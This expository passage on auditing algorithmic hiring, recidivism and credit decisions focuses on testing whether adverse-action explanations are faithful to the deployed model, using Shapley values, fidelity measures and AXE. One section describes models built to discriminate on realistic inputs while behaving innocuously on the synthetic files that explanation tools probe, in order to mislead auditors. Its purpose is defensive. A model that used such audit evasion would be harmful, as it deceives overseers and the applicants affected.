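Some compliance audits compare outcomes between groups rather than test prediction. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked those tools for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median.

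The auditor doesn't have to check whether the selected candidates became good employees, so a tool that picked people at random could do very well. The law sets no passing ratio, but the employer must publish a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A rejected candidate doesn't learn from this notice which of those counted against her, and the auditor doesn't check. Two tools that select the same people for different reasons have identical impact ratios.

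Published audits are also scarce. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They point out that the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether it applies to them, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach on paper. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the 2024 text, the required contents include the system's general logic, main design choices, the relevance of its parameters, the data, test reports, and measures of accuracy and robustness. The provider must also assess what technical measures will help users interpret the system's output. For a credit-scoring system, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The EU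 has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027.

A file of this kind could contain almost everything an auditor needs to begin checking explanations, but it could also satisfy a reader without including any tested explanations. "The relevance of the different parameters" describes the system as a whole, so Model A's file might correctly record that payment history matters most across all applicants while the notices misreport the reasons for particular refusals. Annex IV also asks for the metrics the provider used to measure compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including that users must be able to interpret the output. A regulator could argue that a provider who supplies explanations should therefore show how it tested them, though the text doesn't say this explicitly.

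### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over auditing a risk score never addressed the reasons for a decision. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of new offences over the following two years. Their main finding was that error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

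Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. A judge looking at a high score doesn't know who will reoffend and wants to know how likely people with that score are to do so. Northpointe therefore started from the defendants classed as higher risk and asked what share reoffended. The shares were similar for the two groups, a property called predictive parity. Both findings come out of ProPublica's published counts:

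| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Classed as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Classed as low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those classed as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows and Northpointe on the fourth. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why the two kinds of equality conflict. For any group,

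$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where $p$ is the share who reoffend, FPR and FNR are the error rates in the second and third rows, and PPV is the share in the fourth. Suppose that PPV is 60 per cent and FNR is 35 per cent for both groups. With reoffending rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the formula gives false positive rates of about 45 and 28 per cent. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, or the predictions are perfect, a score with equal PPV cannot also have both error rates equal. The choice between them depends on which mistakes matter more, and better data would not remove it.

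Every figure in the table can be calculated from three facts about each defendant: race, risk class and whether they reoffended. If Northpointe had replaced its formula with another that put the same people in the same classes, all eight percentages would have stayed the same, even if the new formula relied on age instead of prior convictions and so needed a different explanation.

ProPublica's reporters used a regression to estimate that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher COMPAS score, after accounting for age, sex, criminal record and later offences. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020) objected in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the reporters had modelled the effect of age wrongly, and so could not establish that COMPAS depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Because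 Northpointe kept the formula secret, both teams had to infer how COMPAS worked from scores already issued. Neither could change one fact in a defendant's file and see how COMPAS would respond.

### Where examiners do look at reasons

SR 26-2 and Local Law 144 do not call for a test of the reasons given to individuals, and the AI Act's list of documents does not clearly do so. Most audits may well skip explanations, but that is an inference from the written standards, and auditors may go beyond them. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, and federal examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily count how many include a check on notices.

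There are also clear exceptions. In January 2025 the CFPB described examinations of lenders that used complex credit-scoring models. Its examiners had found that some lenders were not doing enough to ensure that their adverse action notices complied with the law. The CFPB directed those lenders to test and validate the methods they used to identify the principal reasons for adverse actions. It based this directive on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, whose notice requirements are still in force.

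Lenders can also do this voluntarily. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies financial technology, describes how lenders can adapt their disclosures to machine-learning models, including by validating how reliable an explanation technique is in the setting where they use it. The methods therefore exist within ordinary credit practice, and a bank could add them to its validation of Model A without waiting for new guidance.

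Fair-lending examiners also use the stated reasons for refusals when they look for discriminatory treatment. Under interagency procedures dating from 2009, they compare the files of refused applicants from a protected group with those of approved applicants from outside it, and the stated reason helps them choose which files to compare. If the bank refused a woman for a short credit history, an examiner can search for men with equally short histories whom it approved. An examiner who relies on a false reason could search the wrong files.

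Regulators have narrowed this work. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*, a commentary that welcomes the change, explains that national banks no longer have to answer to OCC examiners for unintended discrimination. Examiners can still pursue intentional discrimination, including through proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning, which it links to Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, that the rent and employment records lenders use in underwriting can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Accurate notices would help an examiner follow up on such a warning, since many refusals citing "rental history" would show which input to investigate.

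Comparing files can even expose a false explanation by accident. Suppose again that the bank deployed Model A but printed Model B's reasons, so the applicant's notice gives her short credit history as the main reason. An examiner finds approved applicants with two-year histories and no missed payments, whom Model A scored at 8 per cent, so a short history evidently didn't stop the bank from lending to them. The bank could reply, correctly, that a short history counts for more when it comes with missed payments. To settle the point, the examiner would need Model A's score for this applicant with a ten-year history and everything else unchanged. That score is 26 per cent, so the bank would still have refused her. If the files contain no such person, the examiner would have to run the altered application through the model herself.

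## Testing whether an explanation describes the deployed model

An examiner who suspects that the bank printed the wrong reasons has to submit applications to Model A, since only its scores can show which details affected the refusal. In the running example, four queries (the applicant, the reference profile and the two mixed profiles) are enough for her to recompute the attribution and see that missed payments should come first. If she queried Model B instead, she would wrongly conclude that a notice citing short credit history was correct. She would also reach a wrong conclusion if the bank had retrained Model A since the refusal and gave her only the new version.

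This check repeats the bank's method on the bank's model, so it can show that the bank applied the method badly but not that the method identifies the wrong reasons. She needs an independent measure of fidelity to detect the second problem, and the published measures sometimes give conflicting results.

### Three measures of fidelity

Let $s(x)$ be the score for the applicant's file $x$, with higher scores counting towards refusal. Infidelity compares the changes in score that an attribution predicts with the changes that actually occur:

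$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a change to the file, drawn at random from a set that the tester chooses. Lower values are better. Suppose that each change replaces one of the applicant's details with the reference value, coded so that the predicted drop in score is that input's share. Under Model A, clearing the missed payments lowers the score by 32 points and lengthening the history lowers it by 14. The correct Shapley values, 27 and 9, are each off by 5, so infidelity is 25. Model B's shares are off by 24 and 14, which gives 386, so the measure detects the wrong notice. The correct values don't reach zero because that would take shares of 32 and 14, which add up to 46 points when the gap to be explained is only 36.

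Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set $R$ of named reasons, without numbers attached:

$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad \text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The file $x^{R}$ keeps the applicant's values for the named inputs and replaces all the others, while $x^{\setminus R}$ does the reverse. If the reasons are sufficient, the score should stay high when only the named inputs are kept, so a low SUFF is better. If they are comprehensive, the score should fall sharply when those inputs are replaced, so a high COMP is better. Under Model A, naming missed payments gives a SUFF of 14 and a COMP of 32, while naming short history gives 32 and 14, so missed payments is the better reason on both measures. The measures have to agree when there are two inputs and one reason, because keeping one input means replacing the other.

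With more inputs, any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four inputs, in which the applicant scores 20 and the reference scores 0. Replacing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, taking the two largest attributions in each as the named reasons:

| Attributions to inputs 1–4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
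|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one measure. Input 1 matters a great deal in combination with the others, since the score drops by 12 without it, but inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Moving an input from the reference value to the applicant's value never lowers the score, so the model isn't erratic. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real credit models.

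Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, but a list of reasons for a refusal can mean either that the refusal depended on those factors or that those factors alone would have been enough for it. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form to show that the measures differ in which altered files they compare, what they count as a favourable response from the model, and how they combine the results. Once a tester has fixed these choices, the test has a definite answer. The tester has to justify the choices by what the explanation is for, so an auditor who certifies a notice as faithful should also state the measure used.

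### How the Wells Fargo procedure selects reasons

Shanklin and colleagues test this approach on Nair and colleagues' procedure, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application. The bank groups closely related inputs and chooses an approved reference profile. It then computes each group's Shapley value against that profile (a calculation called baseline Shapley) and names the groups with the largest values.

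Grouping can change the notice. Nair and colleagues' ten inputs included three measures of overdue debt, which were highly correlated. For the applicant with an estimated default probability of 0.858, two of those measures accounted for 31.3 and 28.9 per cent of the gap, ahead of length of credit history at 26.5 per cent. A notice with room for two reasons would have described the same problem twice and left out the credit history. After the team merged the ten inputs into five groups, overdue debt accounted for 75.7 per cent and credit history for 30.2 per cent. (The total exceeds 100 because other groups counted slightly in the applicant's favour.)

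Grouping also avoids some mixed profiles that could hardly exist, such as a person with a large overdue balance and no overdue accounts. A model's training data contains few or no such people, so its scores for them are unreliable. Grouping also cuts the number of scores needed from 1,024 to 32.

The reference used in the published illustration is harder to defend. Nair and colleagues set each input at its 75th percentile, which produced a profile with an estimated risk far below the cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference much closer to the cut-off. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused an applicant instead of accepting her. If she wants to qualify next time, she needs to know how she fell short of the standard, not how she differs from an excellent customer. The procedure allows a reference near the cut-off, so the bank could adopt one without changing anything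 else.

Their objection to the Shapley calculation itself is more serious. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Overdue payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
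|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

The method divides the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names overdue payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either named one. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilization, fixing the mistake would divide her estimated odds of default by about 55, but the notice would give her no reason to check that figure.

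Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank this notice differently, and both rankings are correct about the model. If the bank keeps only the two factors named in the notice, overdue payments and inquiries, and replaces the rest, 5.5 of the original 9.5 log-odds units remain. No other pair leaves as much, so the notice is the best available by sufficiency. But replacing the two named factors removes only 5.5 units, while replacing overdue payments and utilization removes 7, so comprehensiveness favours naming utilization instead of inquiries.

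Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead would fail when a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. An applicant with both would keep the penalty after correcting just one, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor, even though together they might account for the refusal. The Shapley calculation would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues ask a bank that uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what an applicant hears about first, but they do not propose a replacement rule. The problem is smaller with longer notices, since one with four reasons would list every factor in the example, but a real model usually has more than four groups to choose from.

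### One model, several answers

A bank that uses baseline Shapley values still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and explained refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 people whose scores had only just passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from everyone in that narrow band, and in the other they chose the 50 whom the trees treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32 per cent of refused applicants.

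Because the data were simulated, the authors could also replace the trained model with the true formula for default risk while keeping the reference group fixed. This changed the leading reason in only about 7 per cent of cases, so the choice of reference group affected the notices far more than the model's errors did.

They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random group also used 53 per cent of their limits on average, but had fewer overdue accounts. Compared with that group, overdue accounts contributed 1.87 log-odds units to the refusal and card borrowing counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had also been overdue, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits. Compared with them,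 card borrowing contributed 1.14 units and overdue accounts 0.61. Both explanations describe the same model correctly, and both groups fit the regulatory commentary's description of applicants who only just passed. An auditor therefore can't call either notice false, but she can ask whether the bank chose its reference group in advance and used it for everyone.

Explanations also vary with the method used to produce them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes,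 while LIME counted it as evidence for diabetes.

Agreement between explanation methods does not by itself show that their explanations are accurate, because developers can train a model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control how much the methods disagree while training a neural network. A firm that used it could show an auditor several methods giving the same reasons, but it would have selected the model partly for that agreement. The auditor would still have to test the reasons against the model's responses.

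The same method can also give different explanations of the same model. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each of several trained models, using a new random sample of 100 people as the reference population each time. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced that to 32 per cent. But for the same type of network on two other datasets, German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the top-ranked input stayed the same in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

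One remedy, summarising the reference population by a few clusters, removed most of the variation between runs but made the explanations less accurate as a description of the whole population. With clusters, the three leading inputs for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with ordinary random samples. Hwang and colleagues caution that the clusters define a different comparison, so this isn't strictly an error. Still, a bank can't establish fidelity by running its software twice and getting the same notice.

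A bank can avoid most of this noise by fixing its reference and computing the values exactly, as Nair and colleagues did with five groups. The remaining variation comes from people's choices, which can matter a great deal for more complex systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied circuit discovery, a technique for finding the internal connections of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. Companies might use such findings in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale applied the technique to GPT-2 small, a language model, on a standard task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. He varied seven choices that an analyst must make, using only options from published implementations. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a statement for the documentation.

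Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these 7,561 picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 per cent of them, located the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28.5 per cent, located it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that such evidence is fit to file only if one statement dominates, and his most lenient threshold for this was 80 per cent. Requiring every analyst to use the same evaluation metric lowered the disagreement rate only to 59.4 per cent. Part of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When he compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent.

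The study covers one small model and one task, and its percentages do not apply to a tree ensemble with twenty inputs. At equal sizes, the circuits were more consistent than random ones, so the technique does find something. The result matters more for a bank that lets a language model recommend refusals and plans to use this technique to document the model's reasoning.

### Tests of commercial tools

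Many lenders buy explanation software. FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, carried out an early independent evaluation of these products. They applied tools from Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, and several open-source tools, to a range of underwriting models. They wanted to find out whether, and in what circumstances, the tools' output could help lenders manage these models as the law requires (FinRegLab, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, 2023). FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) updates results first published in April 2022.

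FinRegLab concluded that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage lenders to use them more consistently. This conclusion is about usefulness, which is broader than fidelity. A related paper by Blattner, Stark and colleagues assessed some of the tools by their "usability" in managing fairness, including the search for less discriminatory models. A tool could do well on that measure and still list the wrong factor first on an individual notice.

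Federal guidance then moved in the other direction when the CFPB withdrew its circulars in 2025. Researchers have meanwhile paid more attention to the criteria for assessing disclosed reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab's criteria differed from theirs. The products may also have changed in the years since the tests. The FinRegLab work is now more useful as evidence that outsiders can test such tools on realistic credit models than as a guide to which tool a lender should buy.

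### Testing explanations against real decisions

A firm could also deliberately deceive an auditor. SHAP, LIME and most fidelity measures run the model on artificially altered files, many of which describe unlikely people. A firm can build a model that decides by gender when a file looks real and by some harmless input when it looks artificial. The explanation method then mostly samples the harmless behaviour and reports the harmless input. A fidelity measure that uses similar artificial files may rate this false explanation as accurate.

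Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid artificial files. For each person, AXE takes the few inputs the explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those inputs alone. It then predicts the model's decision for that person from the model's decisions for these neighbours. An explanation scores well if these predictions usually match the model's decisions across the dataset. The auditor therefore needs the deployed model's decisions on real files but doesn't have to submit new files. AXE doesn't use records of what later happened to the applicants, so it doesn't test the model's accuracy.

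In the running example, Model A refuses people with three missed payments and accepts people with clean records, whether their credit history is two or ten years long. Neighbours with similar payment records would therefore predict its decisions well, but neighbours with similar credit histories would not, because Model A would have accepted some and refused others. The reverse is true for Model B, so AXE would favour "missed payments" as the explanation for Model A and "short credit history" for Model B, if the records include enough people with each of the four combinations of payment record and credit history.

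In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues tested AXE on ten deceptive models built from credit and criminal justice data. Each model based its decisions on gender or race but was designed so that either SHAP or LIME would explain it incorrectly. The team wrote explanations that each named a single input, then checked whether each measure scored the true explanation above the decoys. AXE did so for all ten models. A measure based on altering the named inputs, much like comprehensiveness, failed on three, and another based on altering all the other inputs failed on seven. For one credit model, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while the measure based on altering the named inputs scored the decoy more than four times as high as the true explanation.

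These cases were easy in one respect, because a single input determined every decision and the researchers knew which one. An ordinary credit model combines many inputs, and there is no known correct explanation to compare against. The experiment is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to choose between two plausible notices.

The method is based on a principle that Rawal and colleagues call model relativism. If two similarly accurate models work differently, their explanations should differ too, and a good measure should reward explanations that show the difference. They criticise measures that compare explanations with a fixed correct answer. For a linear model, researchers often use the model's weights as that answer and check only whether the explanation ranks the inputs in the right order. An explanation that ranks the first input above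 the second then gets a perfect score both for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second input is almost irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first in the other. On this principle, an auditor who treated agreement across models as a sign of quality would be rewarding explanations for leaving out what distinguishes each model.

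AXE can satisfy the principle only partly. It uses only a model's decisions on real files, so if two models made the same decision about everyone in the dataset, any given explanation would score the same for both, even if one relied on missed payments and the other on length of credit history. Rawal and colleagues accept part of this deliberately, because they think behaviour on unrealistic files shouldn't affect an explanation. But a lender has to report the factors its model scored, and those can differ between models that make identical decisions.

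An input can also predict a model's decisions without having much influence on them. In the Wells Fargo example, card inquiries over 24 months were the least important of the model's ten inputs but were highly correlated with inquiries over 12 months, the second most important. A notice citing the 24-month figure might therefore score nearly as well on AXE as one citing the 12-month figure. An auditor could find out which figure has more influence by changing each in turn and rescoring the application, but that would require the artificial files that AXE was meant to avoid.

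## Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Equally accurate models give different reasons mainly because some inputs carry the same information and some matter mostly in combination. Small examples show how each cause changes the reasons for a refusal. They also help in judging a theorem by Thackshanaramana that attributes the disagreement to the choice of model family.

### Inputs that carry the same information

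Suppose a bank gives all its customers the same credit limit. It records each customer's card balance, $a$, and utilization, $u$, the share of the limit in use. Utilization is then proportional to balance, so after the bank rescales both to have an average of 0 and the same spread, $a=u$ for every customer.

Three possible risk scores, $2a$, $2u$ and $a+u$, use different inputs but are equal for every customer, so their accuracy, AUC and calibration are identical on any set of the bank's records.

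An applicant with $a=u=2$ scores 4 under all three, against an average of 0. To divide those 4 points between balance and utilization, an analyst needs a rule for filling in one input when only the other is known. There are two common rules:

$$v_{\text{unlinked}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{linked}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

Here $f$ is the score, $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of remaining inputs, and $X$ is a customer drawn at random. The unlinked rule takes the remaining inputs from any random customer, while the linked rule takes them only from customers who match the applicant on the inputs in $S$. Researchers call Shapley values "interventional" or "marginal" under the unlinked rule, and "conditional" or "observational" under the linked rule.

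For the score $2a$, under the unlinked rule, her balance raises the expected score from 0 to 4 whether it comes first or last, and her utilization adds nothing. Under the linked rule, everyone with a utilization of 2 also has a balance of 2, so whichever input comes first raises the expected score to 4 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 2 points.

| Score | Unlinked values (balance, utilization) | Linked values (balance, utilization) |
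|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| $2u$ | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| $a+u$ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two kinds of value coincide only when inputs are independent, and recommends that researchers state which one they compute. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the related point that the choice of input distribution changes attributions qualitatively as well as in size.

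Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but weight can also be moved between close copies with little loss of accuracy. Suppose two inputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. If we start from the linear model with the lowest mean squared error and move $t$ units of weight from one input to the other, the error rises by $2t^2(1-\rho)$. Moving one unit raises the error by 2 if the inputs are uncorrelated, but by only 0.04 if their correlation is 0.98. Brunet and colleagues derive a general version for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The more strongly two inputs vary together, the wider the range of weights that keep the error within a given tolerance, and the more easily an input can count against the applicant in one acceptable model and in her favour in another.

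The training method influences which of these models the bank ends up with. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares several methods. Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, keeps one of a group of correlated inputs and drops the others. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so the input it picks first uses up much of the signal it shares with the others. Random forests train their trees independently, which spreads the credit more evenly. For boosting, the paper's idealised formula makes the first input $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as another, or about 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In the paper's simulations at that correlation, the first input had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on the depth of the trees, so the direction of the effect is more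 dependable than the predicted size.

They also prove that if two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders of importance, no single ranking without ties can be faithful to both models. Their rankings describe importance across a whole dataset, but the same logic applies to explaining a single refusal.

### Linked values and the factors a lender scored

Linked values are the same for all three scores, but they don't solve the problem because they assign 2 points to utilization even when the score is $2a$, which doesn't use it. Under Regulation B, a bank using $2a$ could not lawfully give utilization as a reason.

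*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on health survey records. The paper's linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Linked values still gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it was correlated with inputs the model did use.

The researchers also compared the two versions of Shapley values on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by each version, and set the inputs to their averages one at a time, up to ten inputs. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the unlinked ranking. This test is almost bound to favour unlinked values, because in a linear model an input's unlinked value is its weight multiplied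 by its distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when the input is reset. Still, an applicant who wants to know what would lower her score under the bank's model needs the unlinked value.

Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a lasso model to predict it. Ranking the genes by linked values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by unlinked values, because the lasso had dropped some relevant genes in favour of correlated ones. They conclude that unlinked values suit questions about a particular model, and linked values suit questions about the process that produced the data. An adverse action notice must address a particular model, although its educational purpose is closer to a question about the process that produced the data.

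Unlinked values also have a drawback because they require scores for impossible profiles, such as a high balance with low utilization when everyone has the same limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that such profiles can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. But linked values are much harder to estimate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), because the analyst has to model how all the inputs vary together.

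The profiles that are impossible now may also occur later. If the bank starts offering higher limits, a customer could have a balance of 2 and a utilization of 0. The score $2a$ would give that customer 4 points, and $2u$ would give none. Only the unlinked values show this difference before any such customer applies.

### Inputs that matter in combination

Equally accurate models can also give different reasons when no input duplicates another. Suppose a bank records three factors, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not: short credit history ($h$), high utilization ($u$) and overdue payments ($d$). The bank refuses anyone with a score above 6. It could use an interaction score, $4hu+3d$, in which a short history and high utilization add points only when both are present. Or it could use an additive score, $3h+2.5u+1.5d$, in which each factor adds points separately.

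| Factors present | Interaction score | Additive score | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| Short history | 0 | 3 | Accept |
| High utilization | 0 | 2.5 | Accept |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 1.5 | Accept |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 5.5 | Accept |
| Short history, overdue payments | 3 | 4.5 | Accept |
| High utilization, overdue payments | 3 | 4 | Accept |
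| All three | 7 | 7 | Refuse |

Under both scores, only the applicant with all three factors is refused, and she receives 7 points. The reference profile has none of the factors and scores 0. Under the interaction score, overdue payments receive 3 points, and short history and high utilization receive 2 each, an equal split of their joint effect of 4. Under the additive score, each factor's share is its weight: 3 for short history, 2.5 for high utilization and 1.5 for overdue payments.

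Overdue payments are therefore the largest reason under the interaction score and the smallest under the additive score. If the bank's notice had room for only two reasons, it would have to include overdue payments under the interaction score and omit them under the additive score.

Linked values cannot remove this disagreement. Suppose each factor occurs in 10 per cent of customers, independently of the other two, and the bank explains scores against the whole customer population. Linked and unlinked values are then equal. The interaction score gives 1.98 points each to short history and high utilization and 2.7 to overdue payments. The additive score gives 2.7 to short history, 2.25 to high utilization and 1.35 to overdue payments. Overdue payments therefore still rank first under the interaction score and last under the additive score.

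### Explaining the decision instead of the score

The bank could instead explain the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. Both scores then produce the same explanation. The decision changes to a refusal only when the last of the three factors is added. Each factor comes last in a third of the orders, so each receives a share of one third.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from what the bank chose to explain. Both scores also lead to the same recourse advice, since removing any one factor would get the applicant accepted. More generally, if two models make the same decision about every possible profile, the smallest change that would reverse a refusal is the same under both.

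However, explaining only the decision loses information. Suppose the applicant clears her overdue payments and the bank then lowers its cut-off from 6 to 5. She now has 4 points under the interaction score, so the bank accepts her, but 5.5 under the additive score, so it refuses her again. This difference was visible in the explanations of the scores but not in the shares of one third.

The reasons can also depend on the scale of the score being explained. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probability, because a given increase in log-odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. An auditor who explained one model's log-odds and another's probability could find different reasons even if the models were identical.

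### What two models must share

Whether two explanations must match depends on what the models share and what the analyst explains. The table applies when the analyst computes Shapley values exactly and uses the same reference population for both models.

| What the models share | Unlinked values of the score | Linked values of the score | Values of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every possible profile | Must agree | Must agree | Must agree |
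| Scores for everyone in the population, but not for other profiles | Can differ | Must agree | Linked must agree, unlinked can differ |
| Decisions for every possible profile, but not scores | Can differ | Can differ | Must agree |
| Decisions for everyone in the population, but not for other profiles | Can differ | Can differ | Linked must agree, unlinked can differ |

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a stronger version of the result for linked values. If two models' scores are close across the population, their linked Shapley values must be close too. The average squared difference between the values, summed over the inputs, cannot exceed the average squared difference between the scores. Because this limit applies to the average, a few individuals could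 still get quite different explanations.

The same team shows that unlinked values have no such guarantee. They consider scores of the form $(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal for everyone. As these two inputs become more alike, the scores for different values of $\alpha$ become indistinguishable, and so do their linked values. The unlinked values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$, so they still differ with $\alpha$. The team, then at Discover Financial Services, notes that these differences could cause problems when a firm periodically retrains its models.

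Grouping related inputs, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, can also remove this cause of disagreement between models. If the bank in the earlier example treats balance and utilization as one reason, "card debt", it receives all 4 points under $2a$, $2u$ and $a+u$. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that linked and unlinked values are equal for groups of inputs if the groups are independent of one another and the analyst treats each group as a single input.

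The popular "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP breaks even the rule in the table's top row. TreeSHAP is a fast way to calculate Shapley values for tree models, and this version fills in missing inputs using the share of training records that went down each branch. Its results can therefore depend on how the tree is arranged as well as on the scores it produces. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two trees that return the same score for every possible profile but split on their two inputs in a different order. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked the inputs in opposite orders for at least 27 per cent of cases, while the unlinked values were identical. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) has a similar example in which the same input has a positive value for one tree and a negative value for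 the other. An auditor who finds disagreement using this method would have to rule out the method itself as the only cause.

### A theorem about trees and linear models

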